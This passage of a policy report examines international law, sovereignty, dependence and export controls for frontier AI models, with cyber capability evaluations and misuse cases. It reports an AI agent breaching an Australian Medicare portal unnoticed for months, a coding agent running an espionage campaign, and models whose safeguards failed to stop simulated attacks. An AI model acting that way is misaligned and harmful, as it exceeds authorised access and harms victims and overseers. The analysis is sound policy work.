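Britain goes further and does not accept that a rule of sovereignty yet exists. Its attorney general said so in speeches in 2018 and 2022, as did its 2021 submission to a UN group of experts. Britain relies instead on a broad reading of the rule against intervention, which bars a state from using coercion to change decisions that another state is free to make for itself. Kurosaki explains that a rule of sovereignty could make many intrusions by Britain's own intelligence agency unlawful.

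He argues that AI makes this position a disadvantage for Britain. If foreign spies copied the weights of a British model, the model would keep working normally and nobody would have forced the government to change any policy, so under the British view there would be no clear breach of international law. Britain could impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but it would have no clear right to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use in response to a breach.

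Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. The number of states that now hold that position supports his view, but most of the countries with the strongest cyber forces do not hold it, and custom also depends on their practice. Many of the states most often accused of hacking others deny it, which at least suggests that they do not claim a right to do it.

This disagreement affects both kinds of decision about frontier models. The US government might, for example, order an American company to remotely disable a system that Britain had bought and installed in its own data centre. Under its own published view, Britain would have to show coercion or find another rule that the act broke, and it might fail. France would call the same act in Paris a violation if nobody there had authorised the access. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, the loss of a working system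 could be enough for a violation. The sales contract would also matter, because a buyer who has agreed to let the supplier switch a system off remotely has authorised it.

When a state permits a release, the connection is less direct. *Corfu Channel* concerns acts that violate other states' rights, and lawyers commonly ask whether an attack by criminals would have violated those rights if a state had carried it out. A government that recognises few such rights in cyberspace can therefore object to few attacks on this basis. States also disagree about whether *Corfu Channel* binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts wrote that states "should not" knowingly let people use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and presented this as a voluntary norm.

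### What could settle the rest

Some of the law is clear enough for a government to rely on. A producer state that has made no relevant promise may stop supplying a model, but it may not send its agents into another country to enforce that decision. If it restricts chips or other goods, it needs an exception in trade law. The duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm is also firmly established for environmental harm.

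It is still unsettled whether that duty covers the release of dangerous software, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the United States or China, as it did on climate change. If the judges said that the harm rule covers digital harm caused by criminals, governments would have to test models and warn one another before permitting a release. If they limited the rule to physical harm, only a new agreement could create the duty. Either way, Benvenisti's wider claim that states are trustees for humanity would still need much more support.

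Custom can also change through what governments do and the legal reasons they give. After a serious attack with an open-weight model, the victim might demand an explanation from the state that allowed the release. If that state defended the care it had taken, it would strengthen the case for a duty of care, but if it replied that it owed none and other states did not object, the case would weaken. The reactions to the June order slightly favour a state's freedom to withhold, because the European leaders who complained did not accuse Washington of breaking international law.

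Britain alone could change the debate about sovereignty. If foreign spies stole the weights of a British model and the government called the theft a violation of its sovereignty, it would be giving up the position it has held since 2018, that such an intrusion does not in itself violate sovereignty. It would then find it hard to defend its own agency's intrusions into other countries' networks.

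## How much national AI decisions affect people in other countries

The duty of due diligence requires a state to take more care when it risks causing greater harm. Benvenisti's duty to consider outsiders likewise depends on how much a decision harms them. Researchers have measured how far other countries rely on American and Chinese AI, and what frontier models can do in a simulated cyberattack, but hardly anyone has measured how much a particular government decision harmed people abroad.

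### Dependence on two countries

About 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the online version of an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (first published in April 2026, updated in August). Companies in those countries developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

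CNAS took its figure for computing power from a June 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. Froman gives shares of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, which add up to the same total and may come from the same estimate, so they only weakly confirm it. The estimate counts computers by location, not by user. A British company can rent computers in Virginia, but only for as long as American law allows. For the models, CNAS relied on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The votes measure which answers people prefer and don't show whether a hospital, for example, could manage with a lower-ranked model.

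Most of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) concerns what other governments are doing about their dependence. CNAS listed one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). To be included, a project must have documented government support, an explicit national purpose and a real investment. If the budget is public, the government must have put in at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Otherwise, CNAS judges the scale from things like hardware and model size.

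More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, so governments may be starting to rely a little less on foreign partners, or to disclose less.

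CNAS defines a partner as any organisation whose technology the project critically depends on, even if it only sold the chips. The three-fifths figure therefore includes both governments that own their American chips and governments that depend on a service run by a foreign company, which they could lose within hours.

CNAS also leaves out ordinary purchases of commercial AI services, so the index does not count a British hospital's subscription to an American model. The index therefore measures attempts to escape dependence better than it measures dependence itself, and a country with no projects might be the most dependent of all.

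Some governments train models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Models trained this way now make up about 40 per cent of the model projects, and CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, whereas Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta. For some work, then, being far behind the frontier matters very little. The Stanford memo calls such AI "good enough" and says that countries have often not worked out which of their uses need more capable AI.

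### The independence that a state can afford

Almost no government can train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another three to five billion. They conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently.

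Other kinds of independence are much cheaper. The table gives their rough costs.

| What the state pays for | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Legal control over national data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
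| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or special field | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by the large developers |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

Woodward and Rogoyski compiled these figures from other reports and offer them only as orders of magnitude. A hundred million dollars, which is a small sum for Britain, would be a very large one for a country with a tiny health budget. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. A poor country might reasonably buy a cheap American service now and accept the risk of losing access to it.

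Even Britain cannot remove the risk by spending money. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can afford everything in the table, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it cannot buy continued access to American frontier models on its own, so it has to negotiate for that access.

### Looking for losses from the June withdrawal

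Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the losses abroad from the eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, though that period should have been a good opportunity to measure the effects of withdrawal.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic described the episode and warned that similar restrictions could recur and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story. The possible "material revenue losses" mentioned in the prospectus refer to the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February, not this episode. A developer's lost sales are also a poor measure of its customers' losses, because a hospital may pay little for a model that saves it a great deal, or keep paying for one it hardly uses.

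Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). This figure overstates how many lost something important, because the company's older models kept running. In *Claude Fable 5 Was Switched Off*, a paying customer in South Africa describes opening the program to try Fable 5 on a personal test and finding it unavailable, which was a real but small loss. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped mid-task but don't say how many.

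Governments' reactions are only indirect evidence of how much people in other countries lost. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the EU, like Britain, lobbied for an exemption. But a government gives up very little by asking, so the request does not prove that the loss was large. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) calls reliance on foreign models a "first-order vulnerability" when it means losing the best cybersecurity models. In a footnote, however, the council doubts that the most advanced models yet bring significant gains in productivity. If both judgements are right, an ordinary office lost little in June, but a team defending a power grid may have lost more.

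The time lost to a withdrawal also doesn't grow in proportion to its length, because some of the loss happens only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital saves 100 hours of staff time a day with the newest model and 90 with an older one, and that switching between them takes 300 hours. After 18 days, the hospital has lost 180 hours because the older model is worse and 300 hours to switching, or 480 in all. Over a year it would lose 3,950 hours, whereas scaling up the 18-day loss would give more than 9,700. Scaling up could also underestimate the loss, because a hospital that had used Fable 5 for two years, instead of three days, might need far more than 300 hours to switch.

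### Access as a part of national defence

Most of the worry about losing access concerns cyberattacks. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published results from a simulated attack on a company's network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did the research, according to its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65.

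No public model finished the attack in those tests. The models did badly at reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They also generated so much conspicuous network activity that a defender could detect them fairly easily.

Parts of this were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded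 that trend.

In these tests, models attacked small networks that nobody was defending, and each attack began with the model already inside. The results are good evidence that models are improving quickly at a fixed set of tasks, but much weaker evidence about how well they could attack a hospital whose security team watches its network and locks out intruders.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue from such evidence that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence. Attackers can get capable models through ordinary commercial accounts or by downloading weights, so a foreign government that withdraws a model from law-abiding users may weaken defenders without affecting many attackers.

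A British government trial supports part of this argument. For a month, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their own published code for weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including flaws that could have let an outsider get past a login or run programs on a government system. The teams already knew about some of the flaws. They repaired all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding the time staff spent checking the results.

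But the Government Cyber Coordination Centre also concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, and that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code. So although the trial is good evidence that AI helps defenders, it doesn't show that they need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work does not require a frontier model. They add that AI-assisted attackers have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. A poor country would almost certainly gain more from fixing those weaknesses than from training its own model.

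The argument is strongest when attackers have a model that can find new flaws and defenders have only a weaker one. That could happen after a withdrawal, but nobody has shown that it happened in June.

### Misuse and accidents across borders

The harms from permitting frontier models are better documented than the losses from withdrawing them, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the models. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which targeted about thirty organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic, its coding agent searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data.

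Anthropic is the source for nearly all of this, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified how far the campaign succeeded. Having its product used for spying is embarrassing for the company, but a story about how capable the product is can also help to sell it. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' warnings about dangerous AI serve partly as publicity.

The model's share of the harm is also hard to estimate, because nobody outside the group knows how many of the thirty organisations the attackers could have targeted without it. They used mostly ordinary, openly available hacking tools, and a state-sponsored group presumably already had skilled people. The model mainly added speed and volume. If the group could have attacked ten of the organisations on its own, the model accounted for the other twenty attempts.

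The campaign also did not follow from a particular government decision. The United States did not require companies to get approval before selling such a model, so it "permitted" the sale only by not forbidding it. A ban on foreign users might not have helped because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, a nationality rule is hard to enforce on individual accounts. Requiring companies to watch for misuse would have had a better chance, because that is how Anthropic caught the attackers.

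In June 2026, an agent made by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Both judgements can be right. The harm may have been slight, yet for about three months Australian officials could not check what the agent had reached, close the gap or warn anyone whose records were at risk. A message from the company or the American government would have been enough to let them act. The case therefore supports a duty to notify more clearly than it supports a ban. It cannot show how often such breaches happen, because any count omits those that companies never notice or report.

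Open-weight releases expose other countries to a risk that testers can estimate. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Another test used 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so with about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have found those models less useful for an attack.

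A low success rate can still matter because an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true rate could be very different, though, because one success in ten is compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with anything from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. A real defender would also probably notice after the first few attempts.

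When a country allows a frontier AI model to be built, it also creates work for foreign governments before anyone has attacked them. New Zealand had no part in the decision to build Mythos Preview, but *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, directs the country's companies to official guidance on the risk from models like it. This work probably costs little, and a government could at least add up the cost.

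Worldwide losses from cyberattacks are a poor measure of how much AI has added to them. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that the size of extreme losses had quadrupled since 2017, and a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. That increase and the campaign both came before AI could carry out much of an attack by itself. Losses might have kept rising in 2026 even if no government had permitted frontier models.

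### Rules about deployment

Governments also affect people abroad when they set conditions for using AI at home. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. American developers of the most capable models must therefore evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents if they want to sell to Europeans.

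The Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems, such as many medical devices. Aryan Sharma, a law student in Mumbai, lists some of them in *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026): a formal assessment before sale, a risk management system, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), so most of their effects abroad are still to come.

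Suppose a company in Boston makes software that reads X-rays and sells it to hospitals in Berlin and Nairobi. If it makes one version that meets the EU's rules, patients in Nairobi benefit from the testing, but their hospital may pay more. If it makes a separate version for Nairobi, the hospital there may get a cheaper product with fewer checks. If it decides that the rules are too expensive to meet, it may stop selling in Berlin and perhaps have less money to improve the version it sells in Nairobi. So whether the EU's rules help or harm Kenyans depends on how the company responds.

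When companies apply the EU's rules everywhere, as Apple did with its charging port, the EU gains influence over technology it does not make. But García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) warn in *Programmable Sovereignty* that this influence is fragile if the country that supplies the technology can withdraw it. The EU can require a developer to test a model but cannot make the developer offer it.

Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to launch it in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Both disputes were mainly about data protection, so they don't show the effects of the AI Act. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has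 other causes, or hold back a product to put pressure on a government. OpenAI reportedly paused a data centre project in Britain in 2026, and according to Birchall it cited high energy costs as well as uncertain regulation.

Following different national rules also costs money, and Sharma argues that medium-sized companies, unlike large ones, must sell in fewer countries or accept the risk of breaking a rule. China's rules of September 2025 on labelling AI-generated content and South Korea's AI law of January 2026 have different requirements from the EU's. Companies may delay a launch because they cannot predict who will be liable if something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Völkerrechtsblog offers no figures for AI. Its main example of a penalty, €290 million for the taxi company Uber, concerned the transfer of drivers' personal data to the United States.

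An estimate of these losses would also have to subtract the harm that the rules prevent. If a six-month delay lets testers find a fault that would have led doctors to miss cancers, the delay benefits patients, even though the company's accounts would show only the lost sales.

### What data would measure the effects

Anthropic must already have the most useful data on withdrawals, namely how much customers in each country used its models before, during and after the eighteen days. If use of its older models rose by as much as use of the newest ones fell, most customers probably found a tolerable substitute. The company could publish totals by country and type of customer without identifying anyone. A few hospitals and security teams could report what the substitute did worse and how long switching took. Those that practise switching models, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, could collect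 the same figures without waiting for another order.

An experiment could test whether defenders need frontier models. Officials could randomly give half of the security teams in a trial the newest model and the other half a six-month-old one, then count the serious flaws each half finds and repairs. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre is planning a second trial with more departments and models, which would be a good opportunity to run this experiment.

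Misuse is harder to count because attackers do not publish records. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to set up reporting for AI-enabled attacks and to protect developers from liability when they disclose them. To be useful for comparing policies, a report would need to identify the model, how the attacker got it, whether an available alternative would have worked, and what the victim lost. Independent investigators would have to check at least some reports. If the attacker had downloaded the model, they would often have to find the attacker's computer.

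Better records would still be of little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters. If AI-assisted attacks that shut down a country's hospitals happened at random about once a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of three years without one, so a three-year record with no attacks could barely rule out a rate that high. The record would be even less useful for predicting the fourth year if models had improved a great deal in the meantime.

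## Whether export controls can work without other countries' agreement

A government that restricts a frontier model to prevent attacks achieves little if attackers can get an equally good one from another country. It then needs the other government to restrict that country's companies too. Western governments had the same difficulty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union could try to buy a machine tool from Japan if the United States refused to sell it one.

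### Shared lists and separate licences

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which met in Paris and eventually had seventeen members. The members drew up joint lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own law. Changing a list or selling the most sensitive goods to a communist country required unanimity, so Denmark, for example, could veto an American sale.

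CoCom was not based on a treaty and relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Both governments had agreed to prevent such sales, but the companies misdescribed the equipment and officials did not notice. Members could therefore agree unanimously on what to ban and still fail to enforce the ban.

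The members of CoCom, who had given up the final say over some of their exports, dissolved it in 1994. Two years later, 33 states, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members still agree on lists of controlled items by consensus, but each has the final say on whether to license a sale. If a member approves a sale that is essentially the same as one another member refused in the previous three years, it has to tell the others, but they cannot stop the sale.

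The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to agreeing on AI controls, because China has never joined and Russia can block additions to its control lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members began adopting matching controls outside it. In September 2024, for example, the United States waived some licence requirements for countries that had put equivalent controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment.

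### American rules for companies abroad

The United States sometimes imposes export controls without other governments' agreement. Under its foreign direct product rule, these controls can cover a product made entirely abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology.

Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip and a Taiwanese factory makes it, using some machines based on American technology. The chip never enters the United States, but the factory may still need an American licence to deliver it. If the factory delivers the chip without one, the US government can fine the factory, prosecute its managers or cut it off from American technology.

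BIS, the bureau that administers American export controls, extended the rule in May 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September, although Taiwan's legislature had not passed such a ban.

Foreign companies obey American export controls only if they fear the United States government more than their own. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called this a breach of international law, and France ordered companies on its territory, including a subsidiary of the American company Dresser, to deliver the equipment. Reagan lifted the controls that November.

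The United States has since combined the foreign direct product rule with negotiation. When it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, American manufacturers lost customers whom Dutch and Japanese manufacturers could still supply. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, after months of American pressure. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied the rule to more of this equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from both countries and about thirty others. The Dutch and Japanese governments consented, but they knew that the United States might act without them if they refused.

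### From chips to remote access

The October 2022 controls also required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded by selling Chinese customers modified chips that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries could buy a limited number, typically about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, though trusted buyers had ways to get more. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, were in this middle tier, and the European Commission objected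 publicly.

The rule was also the first American control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS left out weights that anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. It accepted that withholding a model achieves little when people can download a better one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Meanwhile, Trump also loosened some of the older controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. An ally that has given up Chinese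 sales at Washington's request could fairly question that request.

The same November rule also tightened controls on supplying chips to data centres. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Because the licence is for supplying the chips, BIS doesn't have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export, which was the weak point of the June order.

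Suppose a Malaysian company wants to switch chips it already owns, in a data centre near Johor, from local customers to a large Chinese one. Under this rule, it needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and Malaysian law allows the deal. Morrison Foerster add that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

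BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so an American company's data centre in Johor may avoid a requirement that applies to a Malaysian company's data centre there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Some of those countries' governments seem to have been working out the details after the announcement. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore was still studying the rule, and thought it could end the region's data centre boom. In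 *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws.

Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US chip rules, although the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment there since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose by defying the United States, so its compliance is weak evidence that it thinks the rules are fair.

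Congress may go further and put remote access under export controls, but the Remote Access Security Act was still not law by mid-November. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies were already trying to reserve computing power abroad before the rules changed.

### How long a denial lasts

Chips are easier to control than models because very few factories can make the best ones. A model's capabilities can become widely available as soon as somebody publishes the weights of another model that is nearly as good.

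The best substitute available in July 2026 was Kimi K3, which completed 17 of the 32 steps in the British and American testers' simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, which reached only step 11. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

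On these figures, an order that July to withhold the best American models would have denied attackers capabilities they could not get from a model they could download. Withholding a model about as capable as Kimi K3 would have made almost no difference, because attackers could download Kimi K3 instead.

The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, so their overall rating of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a route through it. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how an attack on a real company would go.

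The gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models had already shrunk during the year, according to an AISI analysis reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). In September the Chinese company Zhipu released a stronger open-weight model. An American developer found that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The developer, which the report's foreword does not name, competes with Zhipu and may benefit from alarm about it. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

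The Republican chairmen of the two committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. Either way, the United States can probably keep a given level of cyber capability from attackers for only about half a year without China's help.

Half a year is useful if defenders have the model and spend the time repairing software, but much less useful if the restriction also takes the model away from defenders in other countries, as the June order did. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for the flaws that the Amazon researchers found, but less so for the two models' full abilities, because in June nobody could download a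 model as capable.

The chip controls did not stop Zhipu's progress, even though the company is on the Entity List, which restricts the American technology it can receive. But it might have caught up sooner without them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. The chairmen add that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, restricting chips does not block every way of catching up.

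### Restricting Chinese models from Washington and from Beijing

Some American politicians want to restrict Chinese open-weight models too. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to an essay in Lawfare. The chairmen's investigation found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, already use the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

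The chairmen cite the precedent of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They fear that a foreign supplier will change its terms once American companies depend on it. European politicians expressed much the same fear about the United States in June.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other technology companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Some signatories also have a commercial interest, since people run open-weight models on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards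 Chinese models. Tech Policy Press published a middle view that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce risks like everyone else.

An American ban might keep American companies from depending on China, but it would not stop a criminal in another country from using a downloaded model. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American rules about American models would not have prevented these attacks.

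Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help after an open-weight model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A government that monitored who rented that much hardware might catch some large operations, but it would miss anyone running a smaller model that was good enough for their purpose.

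The Chinese government has a more direct power because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing their model weights. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. In July, officials met with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

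On 16 October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that they would cover deploying models abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software by themselves. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

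*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was not stopping the outflow but was making clear that it could.

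The Chinese proposal is almost the reverse of the American order in June. Lutnick cut off hosted access, whereas China would leave that alone and require licenses for transfers of the underlying technology. A hospital abroad that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as a backup would keep its copy but might not get the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore describe such backups as more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

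If China blocked the release of its strongest models, American restrictions would stay effective for longer without any change in American law. Likewise, China's controls would achieve little if an American company published an equally capable model. Each government's restrictions are more effective when the other government restricts too, as in the assurance game.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. American companies could easily export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, so web browsers came in a strong edition for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers for eight days to break a message encrypted with the weak edition.

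Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption themselves despite US export controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. In 1998 the United States had persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add mass-market encryption with longer keys to their shared control list, but each country still licensed exports as it chose, and Germany publicly encouraged the use of strong encryption. The United States gave up most of its controls in January 2000. Some websites kept supporting the weak keys required for export for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use them, so the controls had made Americans less safe too.

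The comparison with encryption software works well for published weights, which people can copy just as easily, but badly for a new closed model. In the 1990s, a good programmer with a textbook and a home computer could write strong encryption, whereas building a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Foreign encryption was also as strong as American encryption, while the best substitutes for a frontier model are still some months behind. Controls on models can therefore delay other countries in a way that controls on encryption could not. There was also less to gain from withholding encryption, which mainly protects people, than from withholding a model that can carry out an attack.

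### Satellite navigation

The American military runs the GPS satellites. Until May 2000 it deliberately made their civilian signal less accurate, so a user's position could be wrong by up to about a hundred metres. European governments did not want their aircraft and ships to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off. In 2002 they approved their own system, Galileo, although the United States had urged them not to.

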